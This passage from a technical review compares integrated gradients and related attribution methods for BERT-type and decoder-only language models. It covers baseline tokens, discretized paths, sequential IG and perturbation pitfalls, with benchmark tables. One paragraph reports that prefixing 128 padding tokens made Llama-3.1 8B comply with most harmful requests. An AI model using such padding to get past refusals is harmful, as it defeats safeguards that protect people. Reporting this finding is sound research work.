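| IMDB | RoBERTa | 0.169 | 0.441 | 0.114 | 0.033 |
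| IMDB | BERT | 0.117 | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.224 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.341 | 0.190 | 0.163 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | 0.151 | 0.354 | 0.312 | 0.242 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.201 | 0.307 | 0.414 | 0.410 |

Changing only the baseline token to the mask improved IG on both measures in all nine settings, and more than doubled its comprehensiveness on IMDB for every model.

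A third measure, log-odds, also favours the mask token, but its values are not comparable between the two sets of results. Gradient times input has no baseline to change, so its scores should match across the two sets. Its comprehensiveness is almost the same in both, but its log-odds for BERT on SST2 are −0.263 in one and −0.454 in the other. The log-odds test therefore seems to have changed along with the baseline, possibly because a different token replaced the hidden words.

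The comprehensiveness and sufficiency results have a weakness too. Enguehard describes the tests as masking words. If the tests inserted the mask token, they favored IG with a mask baseline, because it scores words by making the same substitution.

Enguehard also ran a variant of IG that replaces one word at a time and leaves the rest of the text intact. In most settings, this variant did about equally well with either token, which suggests that the harm comes mainly from a text made entirely of padding.

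Sinha Roy and Kundu favour the mask token because of the model's output at the baseline. With one token, the outputs are almost equal, at 1.36 for mask and 1.40 for padding. They are 0.05 and 0.80 with 25 tokens, and 0.07 and 1.12 with 100 tokens. Because the baseline output varies with the length of the text, a difference in total attribution between a short and a long prompt may come partly from their baselines. These figures are weak evidence for the mask token, since Sinha Roy and Kundu do not state which model or which output they describe, and some are too large to be probabilities. Even an output near zero does not determine how IG divides the total attribution among the tokens.

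Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) later reached the opposite conclusion about the mask token in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. They compared the zero vector, padding, mask and mean embeddings as baselines for BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the pursuit of goals. They used more than 4,700 tweets and sentences from four datasets, with 300 steps along the path.

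The choice of baseline made little difference, but the mask token was consistently the worst on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, by a small but statistically significant margin. The zero vector, padding and the mean embedding performed about equally well. The zero vector gave outputs closer to zero than the mask token did at every text length. Padding and the mean embedding gave outputs even closer to zero for texts of 10 to 20 tokens, but were further from zero than the zero vector at other lengths. Aghababaei and colleagues therefore recommend the zero vector.

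Both studies include RoBERTa, so the type of model alone can't explain the disagreement. Enguehard's versions assign one of two classes, while BERTAgent produces a rating. Aghababaei and colleagues also kept the tokens that mark the start and end of the text in every baseline. They used six times as many steps as Enguehard, but when Enguehard raised the number from 50 to 250 with a mask baseline, comprehensiveness increased only from 0.345 to 0.352. Neither study isolated the effect of output type or boundary tokens. The evidence doesn't support a general ranking of tokens, so it makes sense to try several baselines on the model in question.

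### Decoder-only models have no mask token

Most decoder-only models are trained to predict the next token from intact text, so their training includes no placeholder for a hidden word. Enguehard recommends a padding baseline for such models, giving GPT-2 as the example, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest either padding or the zero vector. Neither paper tests this advice on a decoder-only model.

A padding baseline requires the model to process padding as if it were text, which normally doesn't happen in training. When software pads a short prompt, it normally masks the padded positions so that the model ignores them. IG can't use this mask, because changing the embedding at a masked position would have no effect and the token would score zero.

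In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when models do read padding. They placed between 1 and 128 padding tokens in front of prompts for ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. With four or more padding tokens, answer quality fell sharply in Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Qwen 1.8B. Asked whether it was human, Llama-2 7B gave an empty answer after 8 padding tokens and gibberish after 16.

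Llama-3.1 8B's answers stayed coherent, but padding weakened its safeguards. It refused most harmful requests with fewer than 32 padding tokens, but complied with 77.5% of them with 128. The Gemma models, by contrast, produced good answers at every amount of padding.

Himelstein and colleagues added padding to intact prompts, so they did not test it as a replacement for words or as a baseline for IG. Their results show that padding can carry a strong signal of its own, and that its effect differs between models. The padding token also differs between models. Qwen2.5 uses its end-of-text token for padding, so a padding baseline for that model is a long run of end-of-text tokens.

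### Attention sinks near the zero vector

The zero vector also has problems in decoder-only models. Liu and colleagues used their Semantic Scope to link LLaMA-3.2 1B's prediction "liberal" to "Columbia" in one sentence. In an appendix, they applied IG to the same sentence with an all-zero baseline. Tokens near the start of the prompt got large scores, and "Columbia" no longer stood out.

To find out why, they examined the gradients at separate points along the path. At the end of the path, where the input is the actual prompt, the gradients match Semantic Scope. Near the start, about 1% of the way along, the embeddings are almost zero and the gradients are concentrated on the first few positions, then fall off roughly exponentially. In between, the largest gradients often belong to function words such as "and".

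Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern near zero to attention sinks, which are tokens, typically the first in a text, that draw a large share of a model's attention whatever their content. Near the zero vector, the prompt has almost no content left, so tokens differ mainly in position. The gradients there are also large, so this part of the path dominates the sum.

The rescaling of vectors offers another explanation for the large gradients. Consider $g(x) = x_1 / \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$, which depends only on the direction of $x$. At (3, 4) it equals 0.6, and it stays at 0.6 all the way down the line towards zero. At the point $\alpha(3, 4)$ its gradient is

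$$\nabla g = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,(0.128,\ -0.096)$$

At 5% of the way along the path, the gradient is 20 times as large as at the end, even though the output is the same. IG multiplies the gradient's two components by the distances 3 and 4, which gives $0.384/\alpha$ and $-0.384/\alpha$. If the two coordinates belong to one token, the usual signed score adds these values and they cancel at every point, which is correct because the output doesn't change along that stretch of the path.

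Liu and colleagues, however, score each token by the norm of its IG vector, and these terms do not cancel in a norm. In the example, 63% of a sum over 20 evenly spaced points would come from the first quarter of the path. A real model is more complicated because it also carries the unscaled vectors forward, but the calculation suggests that some of the distortion may come from the norm. The norms also lack completeness, because only the signed scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.

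Holding the start of the text fixed might reduce the effect of attention sinks. In their translation example, Sundararajan and colleagues set all the embeddings to zero except those of the start and end markers. A token that is the same in the baseline and the prompt receives a score of zero, and the model's input begins as usual at every point on the path. Liu and colleagues set every embedding to zero, so their result does not show how IG would behave with the first token in place.

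### How well IG does on decoder-only models

Their benchmark results are more mixed than the result for the single sentence. The table shows how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell on LAMBADA when Liu and colleagues replaced tokens chosen at random, by IG, or by gradient times input (G×I). A larger fall is better.

| Model | Zeros: random | Zeros: IG | Zeros: G×I | Padding: random | Padding: IG | Padding: G×I |
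|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.26 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 0.41 | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.35 | 1.71 | 1.72 | 0.51 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.54 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

IG used 20 gradient computations per prompt, while gradient times input used one. The extra computation made no difference on the Qwen models. On the LLaMA models, IG did worse than gradient times input with either replacement, even though the zero replacement might be expected to favour IG because it is the same vector IG used as its baseline.

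The Gemma results depend on the replacement. On the 1B model, IG was far behind gradient times input with zeros, but with padding the two methods were level and only a little better than chance. IG's one clear success in the benchmark, on translation with Gemma-3 4B, also disappeared with padding. IG scored 1.34 and gradient times input 1.17 with zeros, but they scored 0.42 and 0.43 with padding.

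In their appendix, Liu and colleagues conclude that IG performs poorly for large language models because distortions near the zero vector, especially attention sinks, dominate the scores. Their benchmark does not support such a general conclusion. If these distortions ruined IG everywhere, it should also have fallen behind gradient times input on the Qwen models, but it did not. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest, when discussing the benchmark, that the ranking of methods may depend on a model's architecture.

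*GrAInS* (2025), a method that uses IG to select tokens for steering a model's behaviour, found IG the most reliable of the gradient methods it tested. This conflicts with the LLaMA results less than it seems to, because the tokens that are useful for steering a model need not be the ones whose replacement most reduces the probability of a particular next word. A good result on either task also doesn't show that the baseline represents a missing word. A method can rank tokens usefully even if the total it divides among them, $f(x) - f(x')$, is the difference between the model's output on the prompt and its output on an input with no clear meaning.

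### Training a model to read missing words

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose changing the model so that a missing word has a learned meaning. Their example is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They work at Guide Labs, which builds inherently interpretable models.

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model. For each training text, the procedure picks a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a mask token with probability $t$. The model learns to predict the hidden tokens from the remaining ones. At $t = 0$ the text is intact, and at $t = 1$ it is all mask tokens.

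If the procedure draws $t$ uniformly, the probability that it hides one particular set of $k$ tokens out of $N$ is

$$\int_0^1 t^k (1-t)^{N-k}\, dt = \frac{k!\,(N-k)!}{(N+1)!}$$

There are $N!/(k!\,(N-k)!)$ sets of size $k$, so every number of masked tokens from 0 to $N$ has the same probability, $1/(N+1)$. A ten-token text would be completely masked one time in eleven. BERT, by contrast, trains mostly on texts with only a few masked tokens.

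Comparing an input with a version that has a token missing is valid only if the model learned to handle inputs like the altered one and the replacement means "no information at this position". The baselines for ordinary decoder-only models do not meet this condition. Madsen and colleagues argue that training on masked text satisfies it because the model has practised making predictions from such inputs.

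If the condition is met, $f(x')$ can be interpreted as the model's output when the hidden words are unknown, but other baselines are still possible. A mask token indicates that some word occupies the position, so the model can try to predict it from the surrounding text. Masking "not" in "not good" leaves an unknown word before "good", and the output for that text may differ from the output for "good" alone. Masking a word and deleting it therefore measure different effects, as the three baselines for $x_1 x_2$ suggest.

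The approach also has drawbacks. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. That comparison also reflects other parts of the design, including a component that routes predictions through concepts people can understand. The figures come from the model's developers, and independent tests of the attribution scores would be stronger evidence. An analyst who has to explain an existing model, such as LLaMA, would have to train a different model to use the method.

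Even for Steerling-8B, the condition holds only at the two ends of IG's path. The point halfway between a mask token and "good" is the average of their embeddings, an input that masking a text never produces. A trained mask token therefore helps most with methods that replace whole tokens, since IG still computes gradients at points between tokens unless one changes the path too.

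## Does interpolating through real words improve integrated gradients?

The sum that approximates integrated gradients (IG) often uses gradients at 20 or more inputs, and only the last is the actual text. The others are blends of word embeddings and baseline embeddings that no text can produce. Researchers have proposed two remedies since 2021. One bends the path from baseline to text so that it passes close to the embeddings of real words, and the other interpolates one word at a time while the rest of the text stays intact.

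### Measuring the distance from real words

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients far from any word are unreliable, because the model has learned to work only with the embeddings of actual words. To measure the problem, they define the word-approximation error. For a word $w$ whose path consists of the points $w^1, \dots, w^m$,

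$$\text{WAE}_w = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \min_{v \in V} \lVert w^k - v \rVert$$

where $V$ is the set of all embeddings in the vocabulary. The error for a sentence is the average over its words.

For example, suppose a word has the embedding (4, 4), the baseline token has (0, 0), and the only other token in the vocabulary has (3, 5). With four steps, the straight line passes through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The distances from these points to the nearest embedding are 1.41, 2.83 and 1.41, so the error, which is their average, is 1.89.

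A path can have a low error without passing through other words. Three points at (3.9, 3.9), (3.8, 3.8) and (3.7, 3.7) have an error of 0.28 because they are close to the starting word, but the path then has to cover more than 90% of the distance to the baseline in one step. The error also treats each word separately, so it can be low even when the words make no sense together as a sentence.

### Discretized IG

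For each word, Sanyal and Ren's method, Discretized IG (DIG), builds a path from that word towards the baseline, which is the padding token. It begins each round by picking an anchor from the word's nearest neighbours (500 in the main setting) in the vocabulary.

The anchor may lie outside the region between the word and the baseline, so the method then adjusts it, a step called monotonisation. Any coordinate of the anchor that lies between the word's value and the baseline's value stays the same. Every other coordinate gets a value one $m$-th of the way from the word to the baseline:

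$$c_j = w_j - \frac{1}{m}(w_j - w'_j)$$

Suppose the word is (4, 4), the baseline is (0, 0), $m = 4$ and the anchor is (3, 5). The anchor's first coordinate, 3, lies between 0 and 4, so it stays. The second, 5, is too large and becomes 4 − 4/4 = 3. The new point, (3, 3), is on the straight line between the baseline and the word, which DIG is supposed to avoid, and it is closer to the word than to the anchor. With hundreds of coordinates, some would come from the anchor and some from the formula, so the point would normally be off the line, but it still wouldn't be a word.

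Sanyal and Ren test two rules for choosing the anchor. Greedy adjusts every neighbour and picks the one that has to move least. MaxCount picks the neighbour with the most coordinates already in range. If the neighbours are (3, 5) and (4.2, 4.2), and both are adjusted to (3, 3), the rules pick different neighbours but produce the same point. MaxCount picks (3, 5), which has one coordinate in range, while Greedy picks (4.2, 4.2), which moves a distance of 1.7 instead of 2.

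Sanyal and Ren's description of the next round is ambiguous. They write that the anchor becomes the new $w$. Taken literally, this allows the path to turn back. The second coordinate could then take any value between 0 and 5, so it could go from 4 down to 3 and back up to 4.5. They also mention using both the previous anchor and the adjusted point. If the anchor supplies the neighbours and the adjusted point sets the range, the path can't turn back.

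Once every word has a path, the method combines the $k$-th points of all the words into one input, computes the gradient there and adds up the results, counting from the baseline to the text:

$$\text{DIG}_i(x) \approx \sum_{k} \frac{\partial f(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,\big(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k\big)$$

IG takes equal steps, but DIG's steps can vary. If the gradient at (3, 3) is (0.5, −0.2), the final step to (4, 4) adds 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to the word's score.

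Sanyal and Ren adjust the anchors because they believe the sum requires a path that never turns back. Enguehard points out that the sum can also approximate the integral along a path that changes direction. Without the adjustment, every point could be a real word, and the word-approximation error would be zero. But the steps would then be as long as the distances between words, and the sum is only reliable when the steps are short.

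### DIG's results with a padding baseline

Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on the same three BERT-type models and three sentiment datasets that Enguehard later used. Among other measures, they calculated log-odds by replacing the highest-scoring 20% of words with padding and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the predicted class's new probability to its old one. Lower values are better.

| Dataset | Model | Log-odds: IG | Log-odds: Greedy | Log-odds: MaxCount | WAE: IG | WAE: Greedy | WAE: MaxCount |
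|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | DistilBERT | −0.950 | −1.222 | −1.259 | 0.344 | 0.229 | 0.227 |
| SST2 | RoBERTa | −0.738 | −0.756 | −0.826 | 0.669 | 0.460 | 0.439 |
| SST2 | BERT | −0.670 | −0.879 | −0.777 | 0.302 | 0.249 | 0.173 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | −0.446 | −0.878 | −0.795 | 0.379 | 0.256 | 0.255 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | −0.733 | −0.683 | −0.470 | 0.708 | 0.484 | 0.470 |
| IMDB | BERT | −0.641 | −1.152 | −0.995 | 0.333 | 0.287 | 0.190 |
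| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | −0.424 | −0.501 | −0.467 | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.230 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | −0.368 | −0.393 | −0.361 | 0.677 | 0.465 | 0.444 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | −0.789 | −1.056 | −0.874 | 0.305 | 0.251 | 0.178 |

At least one version of DIG beat IG in eight of the nine settings, all except RoBERTa on IMDB. Some of the gains were tiny. For RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, neither version improved comprehensiveness, which is how much the prediction falls when the test removes the top-scoring words. On SST2 with DistilBERT, IG found the top 5% of words as well as DIG did and fell behind only when the test removed more words.

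Sanyal and Ren attribute the gains to paths that stay closer to real words. The BERT results don't fit this explanation well. On all three datasets, MaxCount's path was closer to real words than Greedy's, but Greedy had the better log-odds.

Sanyal and Ren also calculated the correlation between log-odds and word-approximation error in each setting. Lower values are better for both, so their explanation predicts a positive correlation. The correlations range from 1.00 for DistilBERT on SST2 to −0.68 for RoBERTa on IMDB, with an average of 0.32. But each is based on only three points, one each for IG, Greedy and MaxCount. Two unrelated, normally distributed quantities would have a correlation of at least 0.98, positive or negative, in about one in eight samples of that size. The reported value of 0.00 for RoBERTa on SST2 also seems to be wrong, because the scores in the table give 0.72.

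Choosing anchors at random provides a more direct test. On DistilBERT, Sanyal and Ren drew each anchor from the whole vocabulary, so it could be a word unrelated to the original. Log-odds improved from IG's −0.446 to −0.834 on IMDB, which is 90% of the gain from the best version of DIG. On Rotten Tomatoes, the figure was about 65%. Sanyal and Ren take this as evidence that being near any word helps, but they don't report the word-approximation error for the random paths. Monotonisation keeps only the coordinates of a random word that are in range, so the resulting points may not be close to any word. The results do show that most of the improvement doesn't depend on choosing words carefully.

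Sanyal and Ren also showed human judges the highlighted words in 50 sentences from each of two datasets, and the judges ranked DIG's explanations significantly higher than IG's. The judges assessed how well the highlighted words justified the prediction, but a model can use words that a person would not consider a good reason.

### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard makes a different objection to IG, that its path changes all the words at once. Halfway along, the embedding of every word in a review is halfway to the baseline. DIG also changes every word at once, and replacing them all with neighbours can produce a sentence with a different meaning.

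Sequential IG (SIG) is the one-word-at-a-time variant that Enguehard tested with both padding and the mask token. It gives each word its own baseline. For word $i$, the baseline $\bar{x}^i$ is the original text with only that word replaced by a mask token, and SIG integrates along the straight line from there to the text:

$$\text{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}^i_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^i)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

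Here $j$ runs over the coordinates of the word's embedding. The method adds up the coordinates to get the word's score, and then divides all the scores by their norm. Before that division, completeness holds for each word separately:

$$\sum_j \text{SIG}_{ij}(x) = f(x) - f(\bar{x}^i)$$

The right-hand side is the leave-one-out score, with a mask token in place of the missing word. An analyst can compute it exactly by running the model on the original text and on the masked version. SIG approximates the same number by computing dozens of gradients. If the approximation is accurate, the result doesn't depend on the path or on how close the path is to real words.

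In the "not good" example, if an absent word has the value 0, SIG gives the same scores as leave-one-out under both $b - 2ab$ and $b - 2a^2b$, while IG's scores depend on the formula. But like leave-one-out, SIG counts the joint effect of the two words twice.

SIG therefore lacks completeness for the whole text. For BERT on SST2, Enguehard reports a gap of 4.82 between the sum of the scores and the change in output, compared with 0.304 for IG. More steps would reduce IG's gap, which comes from approximating the integral, but wouldn't remove SIG's.

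SIG also takes much more computation, because it needs a separate path for every word. Enguehard reports that processing 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days each for BERT and RoBERTa on a single graphics processor. Using fewer steps shortens this. On SST2, where sentences average about 25 words, SIG with 10 steps takes as long as IG with 250 and scores higher on comprehensiveness (0.373 compared with 0.352). But for a prompt of 2,000 tokens, SIG with 50 steps would need 100,000 gradient computations, whereas leave-one-out with the same mask token needs 2,001 runs of the model and no gradients.

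With a mask baseline, SIG had higher comprehensiveness than IG in seven of Enguehard's nine settings. Enguehard did not compare SIG with leave-one-out, so the experiments don't show whether the gradients helped. The tests also favor SIG because they hide words, and SIG's scores measure the effect of hiding words one at a time.

Aghababaei and colleagues did not find the same improvement on BERTAgent, their RoBERTa model that rates agency in text. With a zero baseline, SIG beat IG only on comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about 10 tokens. On short tweets, SIG took 4.66 seconds per text, versus 0.45 for IG. They did not test DIG because it takes a lot of computation and had not consistently improved on IG for RoBERTa.

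### The ranking reverses with a mask baseline

Enguehard tested IG, DIG and SIG with both padding and mask baselines. The values below are comprehensiveness averaged over the nine settings.

| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.194 | 0.386 |
| DIG | 0.245 | 0.269 |
| SIG | 0.393 | 0.413 |

DIG had higher comprehensiveness than IG in all nine settings with padding, much as in the original study, but lower in all nine with the mask token. With the mask token, IG also had better log-odds in all nine settings, including −1.96 against −1.69 for DistilBERT on SST2, and better sufficiency in eight. The log-odds test may have changed between the two sets of results, but this does not affect the comparisons, because each uses the same token for both methods.

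Enguehard concludes that the discreteness of the embedding space may matter less than Sanyal and Ren supposed. The straight line to a mask token also passes through points that aren't words, but avoiding them with DIG did not help. DIG may have done better with a padding baseline because its path reduced the influence of inputs made up mostly of padding. A mask token, which BERT-type models learn to interpret, would remove most of that problem without a new path. Enguehard does not report the word-approximation error with a mask baseline, so this explanation remains untested.

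### Choosing words along the line

Sinha Roy and Kundu give another reason why DIG might fail. DIG picks each anchor from the neighbourhood of the last one, so the points can drift away from both the word and the baseline, or bunch together. Their method, Uniform Discretized IG (UDIG), first places evenly spaced points on the straight line between the word and the baseline. It then searches for real words near each point, chooses an anchor by the Greedy or MaxCount rule, and adjusts it as DIG does. The resulting path isn't straight, but it stays close to the line.

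Sinha Roy and Kundu compared UDIG with IG and DIG on the same three sentiment datasets, using BERT and DistilBERT, and on answering questions about a passage, using BERT. UDIG scored best on almost every measure. However, the comparison changes both the path and the baseline. UDIG used a mask baseline, but the IG scores for SST2 are identical to Sanyal and Ren's, which came from a padding baseline, and Sinha Roy and Kundu also describe DIG as using a padding baseline.

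Enguehard's results let us separate the effects of the two changes if the two papers' measures match. Log-odds is unsuitable because the papers may use different replacement tokens. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency seem comparable, since the papers' SST2 scores for IG and DIG with padding differ by less than 0.01.

| Method | Baseline | Reported by | DistilBERT: comp. | DistilBERT: suff. | BERT: comp. | BERT: suff. |
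|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Padding | Sinha Roy and Kundu | 0.248 | 0.275 | 0.237 | 0.396 |
| IG | Padding | Enguehard | 0.251 | 0.273 | 0.235 | 0.398 |
| DIG | Padding | Sinha Roy and Kundu | 0.301 | 0.238 | 0.293 | 0.371 |
| DIG | Padding | Enguehard | 0.310 | 0.237 | 0.292 | 0.374 |
| UDIG | Mask | Sinha Roy and Kundu | 0.389 | 0.165 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| DIG | Mask | Enguehard | 0.384 | 0.167 | 0.287 | 0.345 |
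| IG | Mask | Enguehard | 0.445 | 0.151 | 0.345 | 0.352 |

Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. UDIG scored almost the same as DIG with a mask baseline, so the change of baseline can account for nearly all of UDIG's advantage over DIG with a padding baseline. Plain IG with a mask baseline had clearly higher comprehensiveness than UDIG on both models, although UDIG had slightly better sufficiency on BERT. This comparison across papers is weaker evidence than a single experiment with a common baseline, which Sinha Roy and Kundu did not run.

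On the question-answering task, UDIG's comprehensiveness for the start of the answer was 0.742, compared with 0.732 for IG and 0.724 for DIG. With 30 steps, DIG took twice as long as IG, and UDIG took six times as long.

### Errors in the integral

The exact integral along each of these paths satisfies completeness, but the computed scores can be far from satisfying it. Sanyal and Ren varied the number of points on the path for DistilBERT on SST2, and the table shows the resulting gap, as a percentage, between the sum of the scores and the change in output.

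| Points | IG | DIG |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| 300 | 0.7% | 11.0% |

Adding points makes IG more accurate because they sample the same straight line more finely, whereas in DIG adding points changes the path. Sanyal and Ren suggest that DIG's error grows with more points because the path gets longer, but if no coordinate reverses direction along the path, each one covers the same total distance however many points there are.

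Uneven spacing may be part of the problem. Suppose that each round starts from the previous adjusted point and that a coordinate is out of range every time. The coordinate then moves $1/m$ of the remaining distance in each round, so $(1 - 1/m)^m$ of the original distance is left after $m$ rounds. For large $m$ this is about 37%, which the path covers in one final jump to the baseline.

For example, let $f = x_1 x_2$, with the word at (4, 4) and the baseline at (0, 0). The scores should sum to 16. If both coordinates follow this pattern, the path stops at about (1.47, 1.47) before the jump to the baseline. The code for DIG in tint, Enguehard's software library, starts from the baseline and multiplies the gradient at each point by the step to the next one. The gradient at (0, 0) is zero, so the jump adds nothing and the sum approaches 13.8 instead of 16, an error of 13.5%. Adding rounds doesn't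 remove this error, although the example doesn't explain why DIG's error grew.

Sanyal and Ren reduce the error by inserting the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring points. Doing this three times lowered the error from 4.9% to 1.9%, but log-odds got slightly worse, from −1.26 to −1.18. The midpoints lie on straight lines between the path's points, so adding them brings back some of the interpolation that DIG was designed to avoid.

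Sinha Roy and Kundu found much larger errors, even after inserting midpoints once. For DistilBERT on SST2, the median error was 33% for DIG and 25% for UDIG. For BERT on IMDB, it was 110% for DIG and 15% for UDIG. They don't explain why their figure for DIG on SST2 is so far above Sanyal and Ren's. UDIG had the smaller error in every test. But its median error ranged from 15% to 31%, far above the 5% threshold Sanyal and Ren used for the average error, so an analyst can't treat such scores as an accurate division of the output among the input words.

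### Tests on decoder-only models

The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly applied gradient methods for text to models like BERT, with limited success on newer language models. There appears to be no published test of DIG or UDIG on a decoder-only model. SIG has been tested on one at least once, in *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025), which compares it with the paper's own technique of adding noise to embeddings.

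They used six models from the Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and three tasks. Known consists of short factual statements, LongRA tests associations between distant words, and in WikiBio the model continues a biography. To measure faithfulness, they randomly removed parts of the token embeddings, with probabilities that depended on the attribution scores, and compared the effect with that of using random scores. A result of zero means the attributions did no better than random scores, and higher is better.

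| Method | Known | LongRA | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| SIG | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.55 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |

SIG did worse than IG on all six models for Known and LongRA, but better on five of the six for WikiBio. The advantage that Enguehard found on sentiment classifiers therefore doesn't carry over reliably. The LongRA averages may be unreliable, because eight of the ten methods have scores that match to four decimal places for the two Gemma models, which looks like a copying error. The test also feeds the models partly erased embeddings, which are no closer to real words than the points on IG's path.

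Occlusion, a form of leave-one-out, hides parts of the input and records the change in the output. It had a higher average than SIG on every task, although the two methods would rank tokens identically if they replaced tokens in the same way and SIG's integral were accurate. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues don't say what baseline SIG used, so the replacements may have differed. Errors in the integral could also contribute, as could taking a norm of each token's gradient scores instead of their signed sum.

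The case for a different path might be stronger for decoder-only models than for BERT. Liu and colleagues blame IG's distorted scores in LLaMA-3.2 1B on large gradients near the all-zero baseline, and suggest that IG can work well when the path stays within inputs similar to the model's training data. But a path through real words would still have to end at the baseline. If that baseline is the zero vector, the last word on the path may be far from it, so the sum would give the gradient at the zero vector a large weight.

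## What happens when a model reads text with words removed?

Perturbation methods usually run the model on actual tokens, so they avoid the blended embeddings on IG's path. But text with words missing can be just as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. If removing a word changes the output, the word may have mattered, or the model may have reacted to the oddness of the text.

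*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that assigns "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the probability to 0.890, which suggests that the comma matters. Replacing it with "a" lowers the probability only to 0.977, which suggests that the comma hardly matters.

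### Four ways to remove a word

Deleting text moves every later token to an earlier position. It can also change the remaining tokens. Deleting the hyphen from "re-sent" produces "resent", a different word that the tokenizer may split differently.

Replacing a removed word with a special token, such as a mask or padding token, keeps the length and positions the same, but the effect depends on what the model learned about that token in training.

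Attention masking leaves the word in the text but stops every other position from attending to it. The attention weights must still sum to one, so the remaining words receive more. If three words have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the analyst masks the first, the other two weights rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The mask must apply in every layer, because otherwise later tokens could pick up the word's information in one layer and pass it on in the next. In a decoder-only model, masking the first token may also remove an attention sink.

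The fourth option is to have a language model choose a substitute that fits the context. The result usually reads well, but the substitute has a meaning of its own.

| Method | Positions of later tokens | Grammar | Other side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Shift | Often breaks | Neighbouring text may split into different tokens |
| Special token | Stay the same | Often breaks | The token may carry a signal of its own |
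| Attention masking | Stay the same | Often breaks | Other words receive more attention |
| Sampled substitute | Stay the same if the token count does | Usually intact | The substitute adds new meaning |

Removing a word can break a text's grammar, which can distort every word's score. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that rates any ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly rates "It's a masterpiece" as positive. Removing almost any word makes the sentence ungrammatical and turns the rating negative, so every such word gets a large score. In a negative review, the rating is already negative, so no word seems to matter. The scores then measure the classifier's reaction to grammar. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*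 (2021) adds that the problem is especially serious for text because models have learned more and more about syntax.

### Shapley values rely on heavily reduced texts

Leave-one-out removes one token from a 1,000-token prompt, so the model still reads 999. Shapley values also need the model's output on much shorter remnants. Part $i$ can join $\binom{M-1}{s}$ different coalitions of $s$ parts. Multiplying this number by each coalition's weight in the Shapley formula gives their total weight:

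$$\binom{M-1}{s}\,\frac{s!\,(M-s-1)!}{M!} = \frac{1}{M}$$

Every coalition size from 0 to $M-1$ therefore gets equal weight. On a 1,000-token prompt, half of the weight falls on coalitions with fewer than 500 tokens, and a tenth on coalitions with fewer than 100. KernelSHAP's regression gives more weight to the smallest and largest coalitions. Excluding the empty and full coalitions, which it fits exactly, about 35% of its weight falls on coalitions with fewer than 100 tokens.

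A random 5% of the tokens in a contract is a set of disconnected fragments such as "of", "party" and "shall". None of the first three methods can turn these into a contract, and a language model asked to fill the gaps would have to write most of the document. LIME removes fewer tokens, but Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) note in *Double Trouble* that its altered texts still lack half of their tokens on average.

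### Confident predictions from meaningless text

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found that models often don't become less certain as their evidence disappears, which makes them harder to explain. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly removes the word that seems least important and stops just before the prediction changes. They estimated importance from gradients and tried several orders of removal to find the shortest remaining text.

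Feng and colleagues tested three models, none of them a transformer. One answered questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset), one judged whether one sentence followed from another (SNLI), and one answered questions about pictures (VQA). They removed words only from the question or the second sentence and left the paragraph, first sentence or picture intact. On average, 2.3 words remained for SQuAD, 1.5 for SNLI and 2.3 for VQA. In one case, they reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

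People's score on SQuAD fell from 81 with the full questions to 32 with the reduced ones, and their accuracy on VQA fell from 76% to 41%. When Feng and colleagues showed people a reduced text alongside one with the same number of words removed at random, people preferred each about equally often.

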